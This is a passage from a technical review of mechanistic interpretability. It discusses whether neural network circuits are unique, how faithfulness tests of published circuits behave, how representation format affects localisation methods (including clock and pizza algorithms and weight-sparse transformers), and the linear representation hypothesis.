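The team then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Chen and colleagues read this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The team also found that an 11-edge intersection of its circuits scored over 90% by itself. The 20 circuits may therefore share one very small circuit, to which each adds a different set of about 900 edges. An overlap percentage does not show this because it counts every edge equally.

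The team searched within the 11 edges and found a three-edge circuit that scored 86.7%. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), and from that head to the output.

None of the three edges is indispensable, since removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is strange because the edges form a chain, so removing one should do as much damage as removing all three. When the team excluded all three edges from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when the team split the task by the order of the names ("Mary and John … John" or "John and Mary … John"), it found sparse, accurate circuits for each order that did not use the three edges. The case against a core therefore depends partly on whether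 the two orders count as one task or two.

The three-edge circuit may do this task by lowering the repeated name's logit more than the other name's. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so it normally lowers the right name's logit. In the three-edge circuit it gets no query or key input, so it can't pick out a particular name, and probably spreads its attention in much the same way whatever the words are. Suppose it lowers a name's logit by 1 for each occurrence. "John" occurs twice and falls by 2, while "Mary" occurs once and falls by 1, so the circuit ranks "Mary" higher. The test counts this as correct, although both names have become less likely. This is a guess, but if it is right, the search has found a route that the model doesn't normally use to answer the question.

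Any circuit found by optimisation may show what the parts can be made to do, like the trained edits at random heads in Alpaca. The search sets over 32,000 on-or-off switches to satisfy a target, and a coarse target makes this easier. When Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning on the same task and rewarded only the right answer, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When they rewarded a match to the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair shared 34%.

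A stricter target doesn't produce a single circuit either. ACDC also compares whole distributions, and it learns no masks. Yet changing only the order in which it tests the heads within a layer, which has no meaning in the model, produced different circuits. They had 353 edges on average, and only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rival circuits should exist. It relies on the fact that many different sets of numbers have nearly the same sum. Suppose three edges add 2.1, 1.4 and 0.5 to the logit difference on some prompt, and three others add 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0. Both sets add 4.0, so they have the same effect on the answer without sharing an edge.

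The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Edges add their contributions to the residual stream, a removed edge contributes a fixed baseline such as zero, and we can ignore normalisation.
- Near the full model's behaviour, the output is approximately linear in these contributions, so each edge has its own fixed effect on each logit for a given prompt.
- The full model's top answer leads by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt, and each circuit's logits stay within $\gamma/2$ of the model's. The top answer then can't change.

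Now take circuits with $k$ of the $n$ available edges, and record their effects as $D$ numbers, one for each logit on each prompt. If no edge changes any of these numbers by more than $B$, a circuit changes each by at most $kB$ in either direction. Divide this range into intervals of width $\delta$. The number of possible combinations of intervals, or boxes, is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2kB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

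If there are more circuits than boxes ($\binom{n}{k} > K$), two circuits must land in the same box and differ by at most $\delta$ on every number. If there are enough circuits per box, two circuits in the same box must also have low overlap.

With one prompt, one output number, 30 edges, circuits of 10 edges, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, there are 30,045,015 circuits and 201 boxes, so some box contains at least 149,478 circuits. Only 145,550 other circuits share seven or more edges with any given circuit. The box must therefore contain two circuits that share at most six edges and whose effects differ by no more than 0.1.

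However, the argument proves only that two circuits agree with each other, not that either agrees with the model. Both could give a logit difference of −3 where the model gives +4. The third assumption includes closeness to the model, which the counting does not establish.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as we add prompts. The proof counts each head and MLP block as one edge, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. Even with only ten intervals per prompt, 46 prompts produce $10^{46}$ boxes, so two circuits no longer have to share a box. The same happens with the finer graph of 32,491 edges, but it takes more prompts. Similar prompts probably produce similar effects, so the theorem still makes rival circuits plausible, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 has them. The linear approximation is also doubtful for circuits that remove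 over 95% of the edges, because components interact strongly.

### Exhaustive searches

In networks small enough, researchers can try every possibility. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found that nothing about the explanation was unique:

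- **Circuits.** 85 different subnetworks computed the function perfectly with everything else removed.
- **Interpretations.** On average, 536 different assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted the activations of each circuit.
- **Algorithms.** The team tried two ways of computing the function, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.
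- **Subspaces.** They could match these two algorithms to parts of the network in 159 ways, all with perfect accuracy.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because a researcher has to decide which activations count as "true". For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. It computes "or" if 1 and 2 both count as true, and "and" if only 2 does.

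The count of 85 isn't limited to minimal circuits, so some of those circuits may differ only in connections they don't need. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more tasks, and the experiments can't show which difference matters more.

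Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive search to pretrained models by limiting it to 12 selected neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer "Scar". Copying the neurons' activations from a question whose answer was "Simba" often made the model prefer "Simba". Copying all 12 neurons' activations changed the model's preference in this way in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common each had the same effect on their own.

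Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, but we would expect this pattern if the effects roughly add up, because more subsets would be strong enough to overturn a small lead than a large one. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from testing only whether the answer flips.

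### Tests of published circuits

Even if a published circuit has no rival, it may be possible to make it smaller or better. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict statistical tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the examples. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

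| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and documentation circuits come from very small transformers, and the last two come from GPT-2 small. The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit that always scored very slightly below the model would fail it, so the failures of minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so each of these circuits belongs to a family of similar ones. Both were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of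 the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often change faithfulness scores significantly. Shi and colleagues found that removing the indirect object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they used activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zero ablation.

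Yavuz found the cause of one such disagreement. In a small Qwen3 model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them only removed a constant offset, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

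A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which connections the researcher leaves active. Some studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, while others keep only the selected edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that keeping all the outgoing connections can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The choice of discovery method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. With attention heads and MLP blocks as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only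 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

Li and Subramani found the reverse problem when they used single neurons as the units. The circuits were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. At the level of neurons, it is therefore hard to say that a task has one circuit, even when using a single method.

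A complete search would show how many circuits pass a given test, but it is infeasible in a large model. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and suggest that the problem's intrinsic difficulty may fundamentally limit what interpretability can establish. Researchers therefore have to rely on shortcuts, and a shortcut that finds only one circuit is weak evidence that there are no others. The difficulty of the search doesn't imply that there are many circuits, because a unique circuit could be just as hard to find.

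### Different edges, same algorithm

Two circuits with different edges can still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model is given a series of random words and has to continue the series when it starts again. The study ran ACDC three times on each of five word sets (very common, common, less common, rare and a mixture of these) in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

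In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same group of words shared 39% of their edges on average, and circuits for different groups shared 37%. Adding the edges found for only one group to the edges that all groups shared raised accuracy on the other groups by 81–97% as much as on that group, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between groups also gave no reliable evidence of different computations. The low overlap between circuits could therefore easily mislead a researcher into concluding that the model has special machinery for rare words.

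To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. The tests distinguished the two. The conclusion for the copying task is that ACDC samples from a family of interchangeable circuits. Adding the edges unique to each of Chen and colleagues' circuits to the edges those circuits share would show whether they are interchangeable too.

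An algorithm can also stay the same during training while the components that implement it change. Tigges and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this when they followed circuits for identifying indirect objects and other tasks in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, they compared whole heads and didn't test whether the structural changes affected the function.

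These findings support the idea of a single mechanism only if we have a standard for calling two circuits the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which circuits in different models may match: what they do, when they develop in training, where they are in the network, how their parts relate to other parts, and what region of weight or activation space they occupy. In Pythia models trained from different random starting points, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at nearly the same time, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions were much less consistent. A list of heads may therefore be the part of a circuit explanation least likely to carry over to another model.

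### Compatible explanations and stated assumptions

Several explanations of one behaviour can all be true. Méloux and colleagues note that philosophers of science often accept this when the explanations serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. In the Dallas example, the model seems to use both a two-step route through Texas and a direct shortcut, so a description of either route alone is true but incomplete. Similarly, the edges in each of Chen and colleagues' two circuits can be enough to do the task. The circuits conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the way the model does the task.

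The conflict is harder to avoid when two explanations attribute different algorithms to the same network at the same level of detail, as in the "exclusive or" experiment. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic reply, close to Williams and colleagues' view of decompositions, that any explanation will do if it helps us predict and control the network. This is reasonable for steering a model on familiar inputs, but less helpful for knowing what it will do on new ones, where explanations that have agreed so far may make different predictions. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that a difference of one node is a good reason to reject an explanation.

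Lin and Liu want researchers to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy meant to establish the cause, list the assumptions the causal claim depends on, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that the output measure reflects the property of interest. Economists already follow a similar norm when they estimate the effect of a policy.

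Five of the ten papers examined in detail used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. A larger audit of 30 papers had similar results, but it is weaker evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and they often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

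## Whether success depends on implementation rather than content

A single network can contain rival circuits, and two networks can also do the same job with different internals. A method that explains one network may therefore fail on the other. If this is common, finding a neat circuit may depend as much on how a network happens to store its information as on what it computes.

For questions like this, Williams and colleagues recommend the distinction between content and vehicle from the philosophy of mind. A representation's content is what it is about, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text, and its vehicle is the internal state that carries that content. Researchers blur the two when they use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the neuron or direction that responds to it. A vehicle also has a format, the way its numbers encode the content. For example, 20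 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature in two formats.

With these terms, we can state the argument in three steps:

1. Networks can carry the same information and compute the same function in different formats.
2. Localisation and circuit methods respond to format. They work best when connections are sparse, contents line up with single units, and units interact weakly.
3. So these methods can succeed on one network and fail on an equivalent one.

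### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose a network must pass on two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, unchanged. Network A uses one hidden neuron for each number. Network B uses one hidden neuron for their sum and one for their difference, then recovers the numbers by halving and recombining:

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - h_2)$$

For the input (4, 2), the two networks behave as follows:

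| | Hidden neurons | Output | Output with $h_1$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Network B | 6, 2 | 4, 2 | 1, −1 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but ablation affects them differently. In A, ablating the first neuron removes $x_1$ and leaves the other number unchanged, so a researcher would correctly conclude that this neuron carries $x_1$. In B, ablating either neuron damages both outputs.

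Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this freedom in linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacements

$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

cancel out and leave the function unchanged. (B is A with $Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$.) The hidden activations can then take almost any arrangement. In one task, a network had to place items in a hierarchy, and the team chose weights for which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. The outputs were still optimal.

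Networks with ReLU neurons don't allow every such $Q$, but they have exact equivalents too. For example, we can duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. If a neuron adds 1 to a logit and we replace it with 100 copies that add 0.01 each, ablating any one copy will have no noticeable effect, even though the network computes exactly the same function. So the argument's conclusion holds for methods that test one unit at a time. We don't yet know how often trained networks differ in ways like this.

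### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known example from trained networks is modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number $p$. A clock face has $p = 12$, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$ and found two algorithms.

Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number. On an ordinary clock face, $k = 1$ and $w$ is 30°.

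The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, using the trigonometric identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of 1. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. This algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention can do.

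The "pizza" algorithm avoids the multiplication by averaging the two points:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. For 10 + 3 it is at 15°. For 5 + 8, which also equals 1, it is at 195°, on the other side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name. ReLU neurons can do the doubling because they can easily compute absolute values, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is approximately

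$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, like 1 and 7 on a clock, their midpoint is at the centre and gives no direction. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

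"The Clock and the Pizza" identified the algorithms partly by how much the logit of the right answer depended on $a - b$. In a network with constant attention weights, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the logit of the right answer depended much less on $a - b$, as the clock formula predicts. Gradually restoring ordinary attention produced a sharp transition from pizza-like to clock-like networks.

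Later research undermines this apparent evidence that trained networks compute one function in different formats. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the joint activations of each group of neurons sharing a value of $k$, including in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the disc that averaging produces. Across hundreds of training runs, the two architectures were nearly indistinguishable. The paper concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single, more abstract algorithm behind both kinds of neuron.

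The one architecture that differed received the two embeddings side by side instead of mixing them first. It kept four coordinates, $(\cos wa, \sin wa, \cos wb, \sin wb)$, whose points form a torus. Adding these coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two shapes as one family.

But the difference matters for localisation. In the torus, a researcher can change $a$ alone by copying in the first two coordinates from another run. In the disc, the network has already added the two points together, so no part of it carries $a$ alone. A search for $a$ would therefore succeed in the torus network and fail in the disc network, although both add correctly. The two networks also differ in content as well as format, because the disc has lost the information about which number came first.

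### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that have the same architecture and draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron's activations across all pixels also form an image, which makes the whole computation visible.

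One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation, and over many generations produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network to a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images look identical.

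In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show an irregular patchwork with no symmetry until the output layer, and changing any one weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network implements the same regularity several times, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect each other.

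The trained network might have the same orderly structure in other coordinates, as network B does. Kumar and colleagues looked along the principal components (the directions with the most variance) and changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out more complicated changes of coordinates. The evidence is also mostly visual and comes from the skull and two other images. Findings from networks that draw a single picture may not apply well to language models.

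### Strong, weak and encrypted signals

A network can also rely on two contents equally but represent one much more strongly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly non-linear. The network reported both correctly on new inputs, but in the last hidden layer the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the non-linear one about 5%. Even the neurons that carried information about the non-linear property usually responded more to the linear one.

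A researcher who looks for the largest patterns in these activations will find the easy property and may miss the hard one. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap between their signals, so signal strength depends partly on the order of learning. But it also depends on how complicated the property is, which is a fact about content.

Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version adds numbers on a 12-hour clock. To add 10 and 3, pick two secret random keys, say 5 and 4, and add one to each number. This gives 3 and 7 (since 10 + 5 wraps round to 3). Their sum is 10, and subtracting both keys gives 1, the right answer. Whoever does the addition sees only 3 and 7, and can't learn anything about the original numbers from them. Full homomorphic schemes can also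 multiply, so they can do any algebraic calculation.

A system can therefore compute with an encrypted number that no ordinary probe could read. Activation patching could still locate the number without reading it. If the keys are the same in two runs, copying the encrypted number from one run to the other changes the answer exactly as expected. So methods differ in how much they depend on format. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why trained networks have simpler formats.

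### Methods that rely on a format

We can sometimes say exactly which format a method needs. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, assume that a network binds each item to its position and adds up the results. In a simplified version where the items are plain numbers, the activation for the sequence 2, 1, 7 would be

$$h = 2r_1 + 1r_2 + 7r_3$$

with a fixed vector $r_i$ for each position. If these vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u_3$ whose dot product with $r_3$ is 1 and with the others is 0. Then $h \cdot u_3 = 7$, which is how a linear probe reads the third item. Subtracting $2r_3$ from $h$ changes that item to 5, so a researcher can also edit it separately.

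Zhang and McCoy derive linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching from the full version of this format, which uses vectors for the items too. The format fits some networks very well. When they replaced the hidden states of small recurrent networks with approximations in this format, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences, the format explained more than 60% of the variance in the language models they tested and more than 90% in models that produce sentence embeddings.

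A network could instead assign an unrelated vector to every whole sequence. The vectors would contain the same information, but there would be no $u_3$ for a probe to find and no vector to add to make an edit. With six positions and 20 possible items, as in Zhang and McCoy's experiments, this would take 64 million unrelated vectors, so it is not surprising that training produces the more compact format.

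### Transformers with mostly zero weights

If the success of circuit methods depends on sparse connections, they should work better on a network that is forced to have them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

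A sparse model had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. The comparison used 20 simple tasks written for the study, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the circuit was the smallest one found that reached a fixed level of performance when everything else was mean-ablated.

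The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

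For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in late 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

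This is good evidence that sparsity affects the results of circuit methods, but weaker evidence that the methods fail on equivalent networks, because two models with the same average loss can compute different functions. The sparse model may also use a different algorithm as well as a different format.

Smaller circuits may also be less accurate than they look. Jacob Drori replicated the main results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), but found evidence that the pruned circuits don't match what the models compute. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a much larger share than in dense models.

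### Proposals for localised architectures

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, want to build localisation into the design. On their view, the more a system supports localisation, the easier it is to interpret mechanistically. One of their models is the generalised additive model, which gives each input variable its own function and adds the results:

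$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each branch of a decision tree applies a simple rule to one variable, so a researcher can read off each variable's contribution directly. Seet and colleagues note that tree-based models usually beat deep networks on data in tables, but not on images or language, where many variables interact.

For neural networks, Seet and colleagues cite brain-inspired modular training, which gives neurons positions and penalises long connections between them. This made small networks more modular with only a slight loss in performance, but researchers have tried it only on small tasks. Seet and colleagues also suggest new hardware with less communication between nodes and more computation inside each one, though they expect companies to adopt it only if it also saves energy. They argue for this hardware largely by analogy with additive models, trees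 and brains.

The analogy has a further problem. An additive model differs from a deep network in more than format, because there are functions it can't compute at all, such as $x_1 x_2$. Yet the same product is additive if the inputs are the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}s^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}d^2$$

Whether a computation consists of separate parts can therefore depend on the coordinates in which we describe it.

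### Whether training favours a few formats

The argument so far shows only that equivalent networks *can* have awkward formats. If training almost always produces the same few formats, the awkward ones may not matter in practice. The results on modular addition support this objection, since networks that seemed to use different algorithms turned out to be nearly the same.

Braun and colleagues offer one reason why formats might converge. They asked which of the equivalent linear networks would still work if small random errors crept into the weights. With suitably scaled errors, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

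$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2 + c\right)$$

where $X$ contains the inputs and $c$ is a constant. The most robust networks therefore have small hidden activations and small output weights. They also all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, which depends only on the training data. The elephant isn't among them. Good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not narrow down the formats in this way. Training methods that keep weights small might, as Braun and colleagues suggest.

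But robustness fixes the format only up to rotations and reflections, and these determine whether contents line up with neurons. If we divide network B's hidden activations by $\sqrt{2}$ and multiply its output weights by $\sqrt{2}$, B becomes exactly as robust as A, but each of its neurons still mixes the two numbers.

ReLU neurons may help break this tie, because rotating their activations usually changes the function. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do. So ordinary training may line contents up with neurons better than researchers had assumed. Still, if all dense models use superposition, they may share a common format and be equally hard to take apart.

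### Whether learned coordinates remove the problem

Another objection is that a researcher doesn't have to analyse the network in its own units. A change of coordinates of the kind that distributed alignment search looks for turns network B back into A. It would also merge the 100 copies of a duplicated neuron into one direction.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations to and from those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

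This objection succeeds against differences that a linear map can undo, which cover much of the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe. It is weaker against other differences. Decoding encrypted numbers, for example, requires a complicated non-linear map, so Arad and colleagues' warning about very flexible methods applies again.

Good coordinates for activations also don't guarantee a readable computation. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses "interference weights". Because of superposition, strong connections could remain between features that never occur together, even with a perfect list of features. These connections would look meaningful without doing anything useful.

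The learned coordinates can also hide a network's real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small logical network whose workings are known. The transcoders could represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. This sum matched the network's behaviour but misrepresented the structure of its computation.

### Whether content limits format

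The argument treats content and format as independent, but some contents leave little choice of format. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all the natural ways of representing a linear property of the input are equivalent up to a linear map. For non-linear properties this isn't so. For example, the two ways of computing "exclusive or" that Méloux and colleagues tried use different intermediate steps:

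| A | B | "A or B", "A and B" | "A without B", "B without A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The steps "A or B" and "A and B" don't distinguish A alone being true from B alone being true. The steps "A without B" and "B without A" don't distinguish both being true from neither being true. So no map, linear or otherwise, can convert either pair into the other for all inputs.

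The structure of a task can also limit the format. Adding 1 twelve times on a clock returns us to the start, and so does turning a circle by 30° twelve times. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses such symmetries to predict the shape of the embeddings in several tasks. But the symmetries don't force a network to learn the predicted shape. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers met their strict test for circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

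A method's success can still depend on content, because a simple linear property is likely to have a format that the usual methods can handle. The distinction between implementation and content applies best to complicated properties, which have several formats that no linear map connects.

### Whether use fixes content

A more philosophical objection is that content and format may not be separable. Williams and colleagues describe a long debate about what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Proposed answers include what causes the state, how the system uses it, and whether its structure matches that of something outside the system. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic test. They count a pattern of activity as a representation to the extent that researchers can reliably decode it and that changing it alters behaviour in the expected way.

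On that test, content that nobody can decode barely counts as represented, so networks A and B might not have the same contents. But the test combines use by the system with access by the researcher, and only access depends on the researcher's tools. Network B's output weights use the sum and difference as effectively as A's use the separate numbers. In the encrypted addition, the system uses both numbers although an observer can read neither. The same content can still have several formats if we define content by its use inside the system. If we instead require that researchers can decode it, the methods can't miss any content, by definition.

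If use fixes content, the argument from equivalent networks is harder to make for some examples. The torus network has a part that later layers can use as $a$ alone, and the disc network doesn't, so anyone who holds this view should say that the two networks differ in intermediate content as well as implementation, even though they compute the same function. The same applies to the two routes to "exclusive or". The argument is strongest when every intermediate step corresponds, as in A and B, and a change of coordinates helps most in those cases.

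### Multiple realisability

Self-repair has also prompted a broader argument against mechanistic explanation. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different physical mechanisms can produce it. Their standard example is pain, which humans and octopuses might share despite having very different nervous systems. The argument applies the same idea within one neural network:

- A causal-mechanistic explanation divides a system into components and shows how they produce a behaviour.
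- When researchers ablate a layer, later layers often make up much of the loss.
- So the same behaviour can come from different components, and a description of any particular set doesn't really explain it.

A system that can produce the same result in more than one way can still be explained causally. An engineer can explain how a hospital gets electricity from the mains, how it gets electricity from a generator during a power cut, and how it switches between the two. Likewise, McGrath and colleagues' account of how later layers respond to an ablation is a causal explanation, though it has more parts than an explanation of a single mechanism.

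The argument also relies too heavily on damaged networks as evidence about intact ones. A network can produce an answer by another route after an ablation even if its normal route doesn't vary from run to run. Some self-repair is only the effect of normalisation, or of other components no longer opposing the ablated one, rather than a second route.

Williams and colleagues add that no level of description is inherently more mechanistic than another. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and each level has its own mechanisms. If several sets of heads can copy a name, "something copies the name that occurs once" may be a better explanation than a list of heads, and researchers can still test it by intervening. But they can't tell from this more general explanation which heads to remove to stop the copying, and self-repair makes those heads harder to identify.

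## Information that is not stored along single directions

A linear change of coordinates can find a feature only if the network stores it linearly. Many researchers assume that networks store features this way, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which networks encode some concepts as directions in activation space, from a strong version, in which they encode all concepts this way.

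The weak version predicts that a linear probe can read some features and that adding a vector to the activations can change them. Ample evidence supports this. The strong version predicts that a long enough list of directions, with their strengths, would describe everything a network computes with.

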